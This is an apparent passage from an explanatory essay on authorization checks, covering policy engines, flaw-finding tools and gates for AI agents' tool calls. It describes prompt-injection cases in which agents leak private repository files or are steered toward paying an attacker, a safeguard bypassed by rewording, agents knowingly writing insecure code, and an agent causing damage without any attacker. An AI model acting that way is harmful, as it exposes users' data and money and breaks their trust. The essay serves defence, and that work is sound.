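Lockdown mode shows that Invariant Labs was slightly too pessimistic about what the server could do. It gives the text something like a caller identity, since GitHub records who posted each issue even though the model can't verify it. But it has a serious drawback for public projects, which accept issues so that outsiders can report problems, because an agent in lockdown mode can't read those reports. DevClass called an earlier proposal for such a filter "interesting but crude", which seems fair. Lockdown mode suits an agent that writes code for a small team much better than one that sorts incoming bug reports.

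The new filter had its own authorization fault. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026) explains that when one MCP server handled several users, it ran everyone's lockdown checks with the first user's credentials. The server could therefore use Omar's permissions to decide what was safe for Dana to read. Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* warns that a wrong result from these checks could let injected content reach the model. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server* says the protection could fail completely once the first user's token expired, and lists version 1.1.2 as the fix.

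### The same attack on GitHub's own workflows

Just over thirteen months after the first demonstration, Noma Security showed a similar attack on another GitHub product, Agentic Workflows, which lets an organisation run an AI agent automatically in response to repository events, such as a new issue. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the agent acted on incoming issues without waiting for human approval.

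Noma's test workflow could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, and post public comments. The researchers posted an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive. The agent fetched an introductory file from a private repository and published it in a comment. GitHub had added safeguards against this behaviour, but a small change in the issue's wording bypassed them.

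This was also a test by researchers, and SiliconANGLE doesn't report that anyone used the attack on a real organisation. It is still worrying because GitHub had anticipated the problem and the agent had no user who might have noticed something odd.

The workflow's permissions were easier to fix than the model's judgment. GitHub Next's *Agentic Workflows* describes a setting that limits an agent to a single repository, to public repositories or to a chosen list. The setting can narrow the workflow token's access but can't widen it. An agent that answers public bug reports rarely needs to read private code. If this agent had been limited to public repositories, it could have followed the stranger's instructions without finding anything secret to publish.

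## Building and testing software so that no path is unchecked

Narrow permissions can keep an agent from leaking private code, but they do little when a path has no working check, as on Optus's subdomain. Engineers have to find such paths before attackers do, or build the software so that developers can't easily create them.

### Three places for a check

Suppose Dana's company can delete invoices through a web page, and a nightly script also deletes old ones. The developers could put the authorization check in any of three places:

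| Place | What it covers | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the edge, before a request reaches any page | Web requests that pass through it | The nightly script, a forgotten second address, and requests whose destination the edge gets wrong |
| In each function | Everything that calls the function, including the script | Any function whose author forgot the check |
| At the data, in a shared data access layer or the database itself | Every query that goes through it | Queries that go around it, exported copies, and effects outside the database, such as emails |

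The Next.js flaw let outsiders skip checks at the edge of the application, where information about who owns an invoice is rarely available. A check inside a function has the details of the operation, so it can apply a rule such as "nobody may delete an invoice from a closed month". Row-level security checks access in the database, but it would not have stopped Meta's recovery tool from emailing a reset link to a stranger.

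Most applications should probably check ownership where they access the data and use the edge only to reject visitors who haven't logged in. Payments, emails and other effects outside the database need their own check in the function that performs them.

### A router that refuses to start

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) describes an application in which an AI agent wrote an API key check and attached it to a new group of routes. The agent did not add the check to 11 older handlers (the functions that respond to requests), so those stayed open.

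A stricter router could have prevented this. The router is the part of a web application that matches each address to its handler, so it has a list of all of them when the application starts:

```
startServer(routes):
    for each route in routes:
        if route.permission is missing, print the route and stop
    begin accepting requests

handle(request):
    route = findRoute(request)
    if route.permission is not "public":
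        if request.user does not have route.permission, refuse
    run route.handler
```

With this router, the application would not have started until somebody declared a permission for each of the 11 handlers. Public pages need a declaration too. A developer in a hurry could declare every route "public", much as some write database policies that allow everything. But a reviewer can search for the word "public", which is much easier than finding a missing check.

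The router still can't protect anything that doesn't go through it, such as the nightly script, and it doesn't replace object-level authorization.

### Zanzibar: permissions as relations

Some organisations move authorization decisions into a policy engine, a separate program that the rest of the software calls. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) explains that when rules are scattered through an application's code, a developer can easily drop a "not", an auditor has to read the whole application, and adding a new role means changing many functions. With an engine, each function makes the same short call and the rules are in one place.

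Google built such an engine, Zanzibar, for services including Drive, Calendar and YouTube. Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019), in *Zanzibar*, describe how it stores permissions as relations between objects and users. Here are two relations for invoice 1025, which belongs to Omar's firm, with names in place of the numbers that Zanzibar uses for people:

```
company:rival#member@omar
invoice:1025#editor@company:rival#member
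```

The first line makes Omar a member of the rival firm, and the second makes every member of that firm an editor of the invoice. The application's developers also write one general rule, that every editor of an invoice is a viewer of it. When Omar opens the invoice, the decision goes like this:

1. The application asks Zanzibar whether Omar is a viewer of invoice 1025.
2. Zanzibar finds no stored viewers, but the general rule includes editors.
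3. The stored editors are the members of the rival firm.
4. Omar is a member, so the answer is yes.

Dana is not a member, so the answer for her is no. If Omar leaves the firm, an administrator deletes the first line and he loses access to every invoice that the firm's members share.

But Zanzibar keeps copies of its data in tens of data centres, and some copies may be slightly out of date. Suppose the firm removes Omar and a colleague then adds new bank details to invoice 1025. A check against a copy from before his removal would let Omar read them. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem. To prevent it, the application gets a timestamp from Zanzibar when the colleague saves the change, and stores it with the invoice. Later checks include the timestamp, and Zanzibar must use permissions at least that recent. Omar may briefly be able to open the old version, which he could already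 read before he left.

This compromise lets Zanzibar answer most checks from a nearby copy. It stored more than two trillion access control lists in 2019 and answered over 95% of checks within 10 milliseconds. Availability matters as much as speed, because a service that gets no answer has to deny its users access.

### Cedar: a policy language with proofs

Cedar, from Amazon Web Services, is a language for writing the rules themselves. The application supplies the facts about the user and the record. Here are two rules for deleting invoices:

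```
permit(principal, action == Action::"DeleteInvoice", resource)
when { resource.company == principal.company };

forbid(principal, action == Action::"DeleteInvoice", resource)
when { resource.monthClosed };
```

Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does:

| Dana's request | Permit rule | Forbid rule | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delete 1024, month open | Matches | Doesn't match | Allow |
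| Delete 1024, month closed | Matches | Matches | Deny |
| Delete 1025, month open | Doesn't match | Doesn't match | Deny |

Cutler and colleagues wrote a mathematical model of Cedar in Lean, a program that checks proofs. They proved that Cedar denies a request when no "permit" rule matches, and that a matching "forbid" rule always overrides any matching "permit" rule. The proofs also exposed several bugs in the design. Customers run a separate program, which Amazon compares with the model on many random inputs.

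Cedar can also compare two sets of rules and find a request that one allows and the other denies. This is much more reliable than reading both versions to look for differences. In one example, a developer rewrites a rule that stops interns from creating to-do lists, and the comparison finds an intern who could see his own lists under the old rules but not the new ones.

Cedar denies by default, but an error in a "forbid" rule can still let a request through. Suppose the application sends Cedar an old invoice that has no "monthClosed" field. The "forbid" rule then raises an error, and Cedar ignores rules that raise errors, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains. The "permit" rule still matches, so the check fails open and Dana can delete the invoice. An optional validator catches many such mistakes by comparing the rules with a declared list of the fields in each kind of record, but it can't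 help if the application's data don't match that list.

### What a proof cannot supply

A proof about the engine does not show that the rules are right. If nobody had written the rule about closed months, Dana could delete last year's invoices and everything Amazon proved would still be true. Default-deny makes it safe to forget a "permit" rule, but not a "forbid" rule.

The engine also has no effect on code that never calls it, such as a nightly script that deletes invoices directly from the database. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) states both limits for its policy monitor. The monitor's guarantee holds only if the policy reflects what the user intended and every action passes through the monitor before taking effect. The monitor must also receive accurate facts.

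A flaw in an open-source business analytics platform shows how inaccurate facts can defeat a check. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Suspected Until Inspected*, found it in the function that deletes a user's access token. In simplified form, with a repair:

```
BEFORE: the check describes a token that belongs to the caller

deleteToken(user, tokenNumber):
    description = { owner: user, number: tokenNumber }
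    if user may not delete description, refuse      // never refuses anyone
    delete the token with tokenNumber

AFTER: the check uses the stored token

deleteToken(user, tokenNumber):
    token = findToken(tokenNumber)
    if token.owner is not user, refuse
    delete token
```

The first version fills in the caller as the token's owner without looking up the real one, so any logged-in user who learned a token's identifier could delete the token, even if it belonged to another organisation. The code looks correct because it calls a permission library and refuses requests that fail the check.

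Yang and colleagues give four conditions that a check must meet on every path to a record. It must:

- apply to the logged-in caller
- concern the record that the code is about to use
- end the request if it fails
- be strong enough for the operation, so that permission to read an invoice does not allow deleting it

The token check failed the second condition.

### A test for every role, endpoint and owner

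Suppose the invoicing application has three roles (clerk, accountant and administrator) and 40 endpoints. Each test sends one request as one role, either for a record that belongs to the user's own company or for one that belongs to another:

3 roles × 40 endpoints × 2 owners = 240 tests

Suppose the rules allow 80 of the 120 requests for the company's own records. The application should refuse the other 40 and all 120 requests for another company's records, so refusal is the correct result in 160 of the 240 tests.

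Suppose developers write 80 tests for an invoicing application, all checking that features work. If someone accidentally removes the ownership check from the delete function, all 80 still pass, because users can still delete their own invoices. A test that tries to delete another user's invoice and expects a refusal would fail, because the deletion now succeeds. A missing check only adds to what people can do, so only tests that expect a refusal can reveal it.

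Such a test can also pass for the wrong reason. If invoice 1025 doesn't exist in the test database, the application will refuse to show it to Dana even without an ownership check. The test should therefore create the invoice and confirm that Omar can open it before trying to open it as Dana. After a refused deletion, it should confirm that the invoice is still there, because some programs carry out the operation and then return an error.

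A logged-out visitor should count as a fourth role, which raises the total to 320. This would catch mistakes like the one on Linkable, which affected anonymous visitors.

The list of endpoints should come from the running router, since a list typed by hand will leave out any endpoints that everyone has forgotten. The tests should also run against every address that reaches the application. Testing only Optus's main website after August 2021 would have missed the subdomain.

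Real applications can be much larger. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) collected 25 open-source applications with a median of 220 routes. With three roles, an application of that size would need 1,320 tests. A computer can run that many easily, but it takes more work to set up accounts and records, get the application into the state each test needs, and decide which answers are correct.

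### Searching the code for exceptions

Tools can also look for missing checks without running the application. One method finds operations that usually follow a check, then flags the cases where the check is missing. If twelve functions delete invoices and eleven of them first call "mayDelete", the tool reports the twelfth. Duarte and colleagues name two earlier tools, RoleCast and MACE, that compare the checks on similar operations this way.

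The method needs no written policy, because it treats the developers' usual practice as the rule. But it finds nothing if all twelve functions lack the check, and it raises a false alarm if the twelfth is a clean-up script that is allowed to delete anything. It could also have missed the 11 unprotected handlers that Deng and colleagues describe. If the new group had fewer than 11 routes, most of the application's handlers would have lacked the check, and the method would have treated the protected ones as the exceptions.

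Widely used code scanners are bad at finding access-control flaws. Duarte and colleagues tested two of them, CodeQL and Semgrep, on 30 such flaws that the 25 projects had disclosed since 2025. Neither found any of them, although Semgrep produced 6,398 warnings. These scanners work well for SQL injection because the mistake looks much the same in every application, whereas the correct authorization check depends on what each application is for.

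### How well AI systems find missing checks

Duarte and colleagues also tested a language model, MiniMax-2.5, on the 30 flaws. Run as an ordinary agent and told to audit the whole application, it found three. It used an average of 59 of its 200 allowed steps and usually ended the audit itself.

Their own tool, ABSENTIA, uses the same model but first lists the application's routes. For each route, an agent writes down what the code should guarantee, for example that only the company that owns an invoice can read it. The agent then tries to describe a request that would break the guarantee. ABSENTIA found 19 of the 30 flaws. For two of the 19, it reported the same flaw in the repaired version, so it had probably misidentified the problem.

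Most of the improvement came from making the model look at every route. When asked for a weakness on each route, without the written guarantees, the model found 18 flaws. Using a stronger model made less difference. Of the 27 flaws whose routes ABSENTIA had listed, Claude Sonnet 5 found 22 and MiniMax-2.5 found 19, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

False alarms are ABSENTIA's main drawback. It produced an average of 77 reports per audit. A second AI model checked a sample of them against the code and confirmed 51%, and one of the paper's authors checked a smaller sample and confirmed 42%. This means someone has to read about two reports for each real flaw. Computing cost is a smaller concern, with a median of $44 per audit and a maximum of $316.

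Yang and colleagues address a different weakness, which is that a model can mistake code that resembles a check for a real one. The model they use reported no problem with the token-deletion function. In their tool, FLINT, the model can flag an operation as needing a check but can't clear it. An operation is cleared only after a conventional program traces where the values in the check come from and confirms that they restrict the caller's access to the record involved.

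In a test on 69 pairs of vulnerable and repaired endpoints, FLINT reported 85.2% of the vulnerable versions, while the same model without FLINT reported 46.7%. These results are not directly comparable with ABSENTIA's 19 out of 30, because ABSENTIA had to find each flaw somewhere in a whole application.

FLINT also found 112 previously unknown flaws in popular open-source software. The count is the researchers' own, though Mattermost, which makes a workplace chat program, has confirmed the flaw they reported to it. Both papers are preprints, but their early results are far better than those of the conventional scanners. Attackers can run such tools on open-source code as easily as its developers can.

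### How often AI-written applications lack a check

Deng and colleagues made the most detailed measurement so far. They collected 9,041 open-source applications in which AI had written at least 90% of the code, mostly with Claude Code or Lovable, and randomly chose 200 of the live web applications. AI auditors reported 2,125 distinct candidate flaws in them. An automated check reduced these to 1,287, which two of the researchers reviewed, keeping the 1,186 that both considered exploitable.

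Of the 200 applications, 64% had at least one flaw in OWASP's broken access control category. This category had the most flaws, 339, and 77% of them were in server code. The scan of Lovable's showcase gave a much lower figure, 10.3%, but unlike Deng and colleagues' study, it did not examine the source code.

The 64% is worrying for software that is already in use, but it doesn't show that AI writes less secure code than people do, because the study had no human-written applications for comparison. It also can't be compared with OWASP's 3.73%, which seems to be an average for individual weaknesses.

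Some of the flaws are fairly easy to avoid. Deng and colleagues chose 70 flaws of all kinds and had AI agents repeat the tasks that had produced them, three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. These are some of the results:

| Condition | Runs in which the flaw returned |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, short request | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model | 26.2% |
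| Terra, told to review its changes | 23.8% |
| Terra, told the code must be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Terra, with a set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Terra, with detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |

The stronger model was no better than Terra, but asking for production-ready code more than halved the rate. Detailed technical instructions made the results worse, apparently because the agent followed them literally and used less of its own judgment. In about a fifth of the runs where the flaw returned, the agent had recognised the risk and written the insecure code anyway, so a check outside the model should block the release.

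*BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents build complete server programs, found that current models struggle with authorization and that having them check their own work only partly helps.

### Can a scanner know the intended policy?

A common objection to all these tools is that no scanner can determine who is supposed to have access. Duarte and colleagues give the example of an invoice page that returns any invoice to any logged-in user. The page is faulty if each invoice is private to one company, but the same code would be correct in an application where everyone shares invoices.

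The objection is right when a tool has only the code to work from. ABSENTIA and FLINT infer the policy from clues such as an "owner" field, and a wrong guess can produce a false alarm or hide a real flaw. Better models will guess more accurately, but they can't find out what was intended if nobody recorded it. In the study of AI-written applications, 55.5% of the flaws broke a security requirement that the user's request had not stated.

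Developers can remove much of the guessing by declaring the policy. A tool can then report every route without a declared permission, even if it has no information about invoices. It can also check that each function that deletes an invoice first calls the policy engine with the stored invoice. People still have to decide whether the policy is right, but they can review a page or two of rules instead of the whole application. The median server program in Duarte and colleagues' collection had 151,000 lines of code.

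A declared policy can also supply the expected answers for the 240 tests, but those tests won't detect mistakes in the policy itself. If someone writes a rule that lets clerks delete any company's invoices, tests based on that rule will pass when Dana deletes invoice 1025. A person should therefore decide the answers separately for at least the 120 tests that try another company's records. This takes very little work in this application, because the answer is always to refuse.

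## Deciding on each of an AI agent's actions outside the model

Developers can run 240 tests on the invoicing application because they wrote all of its routes in advance. An AI agent chooses its tool calls as it works, so the software around it has to decide whether to allow each call when the agent proposes it.

### What changes when an agent does the work

Suppose Dana asks an agent to prepare a report from last month's invoices and send it to her accountant. The agent chooses the steps. It could add up the figures on her laptop or upload the invoices to an online service. Both methods produce the same report, but uploading discloses her company's invoices to another firm. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that permission for one way of reaching a goal need not cover another. In conventional software, a developer would have chosen the method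 before anyone granted a permission.

The content an agent reads can also change what it does next. A supplier could put a prompt injection in an invoice, much as the researchers put one in a GitHub issue to make an agent publish its user's salary.

Some actions also run long after somebody approved them. If Dana approves an email on Monday for delivery on Friday, and her company changes accountants on Wednesday, the approval is out of date by the time the email goes out. Zhou and Zhang describe similar problems with helper agents, which may carry on after the main agent has changed its plan, and with retries, which may repeat an operation that already succeeded.

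### Why the model cannot be its own gate

The easiest safeguard is to write the limits into the agent's instructions and trust the model to follow them. PocketOS's agent had such instructions. A model fails all three of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor.

A model is not tamper-proof, because the text it reads can change its behaviour. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, object that when limits are set in a prompt, the same model must interpret untrusted data and enforce its own limits, so an attack that fools the model also disables the enforcement.

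The system also doesn't always apply the rule. When a conversation gets too long, the software around the model usually replaces older parts with a summary, which may leave the rule out. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a test in which such summaries kept only 17% of the user's constraints on average.

And nobody can analyse a large language model completely enough to show that it will always refuse a particular call.

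The gate should work without relying on the model's good judgment, though that judgment is worth having. The best objection is that newer models resist these attacks well. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) tried 18 attacks on GitHub tasks against each of three configurations of Anthropic's Claude models, and none succeeded, even with no guard in place. But 18 failed attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 15%, and a real attacker can change the wording and try again. PocketOS's agent also did its damage without any attacker.

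### A gate for tool calls

An agent acts on the world mostly through tool calls, each of which names a function and gives its arguments. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that software should authorize each call separately instead of trusting the agent from the start. This is complete mediation applied to agents. A gate for tool calls works roughly like this:

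1. The agent proposes a call.
2. The gate checks that the arguments have the right form and works out which resource they refer to.
3. The gate looks up the rules for this tool and this task.
4. It allows the call, denies it, or asks a person.
5. If the answer is to allow, the gate runs the tool and returns the result to the agent.

Suppose Dana tells her agent to read her new email and then pay $100 to Acme Paper. The payment tool is send_money(recipient, amount). Before the agent reads anything, the gate turns her request into a rule that permits one payment of $100 to Acme Paper:

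```
checkPayment(call, rule):
    if call.recipient is not rule.recipient, deny
    if call.amount is more than rule.amount, ask Dana
    if rule.paymentsLeft is 0, deny
    subtract 1 from rule.paymentsLeft
    run the payment
```

One of the emails claims that Acme Paper has a new name and that Dana should pay Birch Ltd instead. These are some calls the agent might then propose:

| Proposed call | Where the recipient came from | Decision |
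| --- | --- | --- |
| send_money("Acme Paper", 100) | Dana's request | Allow |
| send_money("Birch Ltd", 100) | The email | Deny |
| send_money("Acme Paper", 120) | Dana's request | Ask Dana |
| send_money("Acme Paper", 100), a second time | Dana's request | Deny |

The gate only compares two names, so it blocks the payment to Birch Ltd even if the email's instructions fully control the model's output. A list of approved tools would have let the payment through, because send_money is on the list.

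The rule is harder to write if Dana asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email. The right recipient is now named in an email too, so the gate can't reject every name that came from one. Progent, ToolFence and Agenra are designs for such a gate that handle this problem differently.

### The AgentDojo benchmark

Researchers often test these gates on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks in banking, Slack messaging, travel booking and office work. The agent has working tools and an ordinary task from a user. An attacker has planted instructions in some of the data the tools return, such as an email telling the agent to send money elsewhere.

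The benchmark's two main measures are the attack success rate, which is the share of runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's task, and task completion, which is the share in which it finishes the user's task. A gate needs good results on both, because denying every call would stop every attack but also block the calls the user's task needs.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) used 609 combinations of task and attack. In 524 of them, the attacker needed a tool that the user's task didn't. In the other 85, the attacker misused a tool that the task required, as in the payment to Birch Ltd. A gate that checks only tool names can therefore score fairly well without stopping that payment.

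### Progent: rules on tools and their arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate whose policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool when its arguments meet certain conditions, such as the recipient being Acme Paper. Like Cedar, Progent gives "forbid" rules precedence and blocks any call that no rule matches. When it blocks a call, it normally sends the agent an error explaining why, so the agent can try something else.

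A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. After a tool returns data, the model may propose a new policy. Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. Progent applies the new policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that P′ allows nothing that P did not. Otherwise the change is an expansion, and somebody has to approve it. Replacing Acme Paper with Birch Ltd counts as an expansion, even though the new policy still allows only one recipient. A solver, a program that can settle such logical questions exactly, makes the comparison, so a hostile email cannot influence it.

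In the example of the emailed bill, the first policy lets the agent read the email but not pay anyone. Once the agent has read the bill, the model proposes a rule allowing a payment to the supplier, and Dana has to approve it. If another email has tricked the model into proposing a rule that allows a payment to Birch Ltd, Dana is asked to approve that rule instead. The solver treats both rules as expansions, so the protection depends on Dana noticing the wrong name.

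On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, with OpenAI's GPT-4o both running the agent and generating the policies. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten other kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that Progent maintained task completion on both benchmarks, and they show those results in charts.

They got these figures by approving every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% is therefore evidence that a model can write good rules, but not that the approval step works, because that step stopped nothing in this test. The first policy, with no updates, brought the rate down to 2.5%. When a person reviewed every policy, the rate fell to 0%, but the researchers assumed that the reviewer would always restrict whom send_money could pay and would reject any malicious address, which comes close to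 assuming the result.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (March 2026) warned that hostile tool results could lead Progent to relax its own rules. The May revision of Progent requires approval for any expansion of permissions, which answers the criticism only if the approver rejects unsafe expansions.

Progent also assumes that the user's request is honest and that the attacker can't change the model or its standing instructions. Its operators have to trust the solver, the code that intercepts the calls, and whoever approves expansions.

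### ToolFence: where each value came from

ToolFence can handle the emailed bill without asking Dana, because its rules can say where an argument must come from. A language model turns her request into permissions before the agent starts, using only the request and a reviewed list of tools. Each permission places one of three conditions on each argument:

- It must equal a value in the user's request.
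- It must come from a named field in the result of a named tool, which has to have run in the current session.
- The agent may choose it freely, because it doesn't affect who gets money or data.

Suppose Dana writes, "Pay $100 to the supplier on the bill in Tuesday's email." The permission might look like this:

```
send_money
    recipient: the payee field of the bill in Tuesday's email
    amount: 100, from Dana's request
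    uses: 1
```

Another email that names Birch Ltd has no effect, because the permission specifies a different source. The permission can also be used only once, so the agent can't pay the same bill twice. Ordinary code makes these comparisons. Text from a tool can supply a value that a permission requires, but it can never create a permission.

The first set of permissions may not cover a step the task needs, such as searching a shared drive for the bill. The call then goes to a second language model, separate from the agent, which can grant a narrow new permission. The gate checks the call again before running it.

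Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks. These are the results for an agent running Alibaba's Qwen3-max, where completion is the rate on tasks without an attack:

| Benchmark | Kind of attack | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ToolFence | Completion, no defence | Completion, ToolFence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo | Instructions in tool results | 21.2% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
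| ASB | Instructions in tool results or stored memory | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| MCPTox | Instructions in tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |
| AgentLAB | Instructions spread over many steps | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |

The agent completed more AgentDojo tasks under attack with ToolFence (62.1%) than without it (55.2%), probably because it returned to the user's task after a refusal.

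The conditions on arguments provide most of the security. In a test on ASB with another model, Llama 3.3 70B, removing them raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%. The second language model mainly helps the agent complete tasks. Without it, the agent completed 35.8% of tasks under attack, compared with 44.3% for the full system and 40.1% for an agent with no defence.

The AgentLAB result is much weaker. AgentLAB's attacks plant several records that each look harmless, so that the malicious action seems necessary to the task. Li and colleagues say the reviewing model may then approve permissions that are too broad.

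Like Progent, ToolFence relies on the user's request being genuine. In a separate test with 285 unauthorized calls, its full set of checks let five through, all from one task in which the request itself gave the attacker's account number as that of the user's new landlord. No check on where a value came from can catch this. ToolFence's operators also have to trust the list of tools and two language models, one that writes the permissions and one that reviews exceptions.

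### Agenra: permissions that run out

A permission for one payment is gone once the agent has used it, so the order of calls can matter. Suppose Dana's agent may delete invoice 1024 once and invoice 1026 once. The gate searches the permissions in order and uses the first one that fits:

permission 1: delete 1026, once

permission 2: delete 1024, once

Somebody then widens permission 1 to cover either invoice, which looks harmless:

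| Calls, in order | Old policy | Widened policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1026, then 1024 | Both allowed | Both allowed |
| 1024, then 1026 | Both allowed | Second call denied |
| 1024, then 1024 again | Second call denied | Both allowed |

Under the widened policy, deleting 1024 uses up permission 1 and leaves no permission to delete 1026. The policy also lets the agent delete 1024 twice, which would matter more if the action were a payment. Checking calls one at a time would not show that the policy now blocks a legitimate sequence and allows a forbidden one.

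Agenra is a policy language and a gate designed for rules of this kind. In an example from Shivakumar and colleagues, an agent is to send Alice the public parts of a private report. The application's developers write the policy, and no model is involved. The policy requires the text to come from a particular function that removes the private fields and the address to come from the company directory, and it limits the agent to one message.

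The agent handles the text and the address through references, while the gate stores the actual values and records which call produced each one, so the agent can't present the private report as the public summary. If the directory returns two different addresses for Alice, the gate stops accepting either. For an emailed bill, the developers would name a trusted supplier directory in the policy, and the agent could pay only the account listed there.

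The core of the gate runs in Lean, the proof-checking program that Amazon used for Cedar. Shivakumar and colleagues proved, for example, that the core uses up a permission before the tool runs and never exceeds a limit. They also built a check that compares an old policy with a new one and can certify that every sequence of calls that used to work still does. They tried it on 51 policy changes they wrote themselves. It certified all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that broke at least one.

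A new policy can pass this check and still be unsafe. For example, raising the message limit from one to two breaks nothing, so the change passes, but the agent can then send the report twice.

The trials of Agenra with live agents were small. Without a guard, an agent running the model Qwen sent the private report in 15 of 20 attacks, and one running Hermes did so in one of 20. With Agenra, neither agent sent it. Both agents completed all five tasks when there was no attack. Under attack, Qwen completed five of 20 tasks and Hermes 10, with or without Agenra. A simpler guard that the researchers wrote by hand for this task did just as well as Agenra, so the case for Agenra rests on its proofs and easier maintenance.

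The proofs cover the core but not the Python code that translates policies, passes calls to the core and runs the tools. They also apply only if the gate handles one call at a time and the developers have described each tool correctly. In one test, the description of a tool that deleted several items at once listed only some of its effects, and the gate allowed a deletion that nobody had authorized.

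### Following the data instead of the call

Each call in the GitHub attack was acceptable on its own. Rules that check each call's arguments are little help, because the leaked salary was in free text, and the text of a proposed change is different every time.

Tracking the flow of data deals with this better. The software gives each value a label and works out the label of anything made from it. If private is a higher level than public, the rule is

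label(result) = the highest label among the inputs

A summary of a public issue and a private file is therefore private, however the agent words it, and the gate blocks it from public repositories. Agenra uses such privacy labels alongside its other rules.

Two well-known systems, CaMeL and FIDES, defend agents mainly by controlling data flow. As Li and colleagues describe it, CaMeL has one language model write a plan from the user's request alone. Another model reads the untrusted data but can't change the plan, and a special interpreter tracks where each value came from and who may receive it. FIDES labels messages, arguments and tool results by secrecy and trustworthiness, and can replace a sensitive result with a variable so that the agent never sees the contents.

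Keeping untrusted text away from the plan protects better than checking calls afterwards, but it makes agents less flexible. In Li and colleagues' AgentDojo tests with Qwen3-max, CaMeL and ToolFence both stopped every attack. Without an attack, CaMeL completed only 43.1% of the tasks, compared with 66.3% for an undefended agent. On a sample of tasks, CaMeL took almost 13 times as long as the undefended agent, and ToolFence took 1.6 times as long. These figures come from researchers behind a rival design, who used the same model for both of CaMeL's roles, so CaMeL's own developers might well get better results.

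Trust labels can also spread too far. Shah and Kathrotia note that if software summarizes a long conversation and gives the summary the lowest trust level of anything in the conversation, one untrusted web page makes the whole summary untrusted. The agent may then be unable to use its own notes.

The two approaches work well together. Shivakumar and colleagues implemented the report task with both CaMeL's policy engine and their own. Both engines gave the correct answer in all 416 test cases, but the researchers had to add code to CaMeL to handle the recipient, the limit on messages and the approvals.

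### Approving one exact call

When the gate asks a person, the answer has to apply to something specific. Here is a common weak design and a stronger one:

```
BEFORE: Dana approves a description

ask Dana, "Send the report to the accountant?"
if she agrees, run the next send that the agent proposes

AFTER: Dana approves one call

show Dana the tool, the recipient and the text of the report
if she agrees, store a permit for exactly that call
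when the agent proposes a call:
    if no unused permit matches it exactly, refuse
    mark the permit as used
    run the call
```

In the weak design, the agent could edit the report or change the recipient after Dana agreed. Agenra uses the stronger design. Its permit records the operation, the arguments and the identity of each value, and the gate uses up the permit before the tool runs. An edited report needs a new approval, and so does a regenerated one, even if the text is identical. This is stricter than safety requires, and approving the same text twice may annoy users.

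Dana's approval has to reach the gate without passing through the agent, which could otherwise forge it. In Millstone and colleagues' design, the gate holds the call where the agent can't change it and denies it if no decision arrives in time. An approval also can't override a rule that forbids the call.

### The gap between the check and the action

A correct decision can become wrong before the action happens. Suppose the gate approves sending report.pdf, and another program then replaces the file. The mail tool sends a document that the gate never checked. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The gate can help by saving the content it checked and passing that copy to the tool. Zhou and Zhang describe another solution, a system called ZTAC, which identifies the actual object before the decision and checks at the moment of use that the operation reaches the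 same object.

Usage limits have the same weakness. If two agents share a permission for one payment and propose a call at the same moment, both calls may pass the check before either payment is counted, and both payments go through. ToolFence prevents this by checking the limit and reserving the payment in one indivisible step.

Sometimes the gate can't tell whether an action happened, for example when the bank's server stops responding. If the gate restores the permission, the agent may pay twice, but if it doesn't, the supplier may get nothing. ToolFence keeps the payment reserved until someone finds out whether it went through. Agenra counts the attempt as used even if the tool reports a failure. Both approaches are sensible for payments because a late payment is easier to fix than a duplicate.

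The gate should check a delayed action again just before it runs. If Dana's email to her company's accountant is scheduled for Friday and the company changes accountants before then, a second check on Friday can catch the change.

### Approval fatigue

Asking a person for permission works only if they read the prompt. Li and colleagues cite a March 2026 report from Anthropic that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts. This fits with Invariant Labs' claim that many users choose "Always Allow". But a high acceptance rate is weak evidence of carelessness, since most of the calls may have been harmless.

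When harmful calls are rare, few people would keep reading each request carefully. Suppose an agent asks Dana to approve 50 calls every working day, and one call in 1,000 is harmful. She would see a harmful one about once a month, after roughly a thousand harmless ones.

Better rules can reduce the number of questions. In Progent's tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of policy updates were expansions that needed approval. If rules settled 47 of Dana's 50 daily calls, she might well read the other three. This is untested, because the evaluations of Progent, ToolFence and Agenra don't measure how carefully ordinary users review requests over weeks of work. For now it seems best to ask only about actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and deletions, and to let rules decide the rest.

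### Wrong rules and hostile answers

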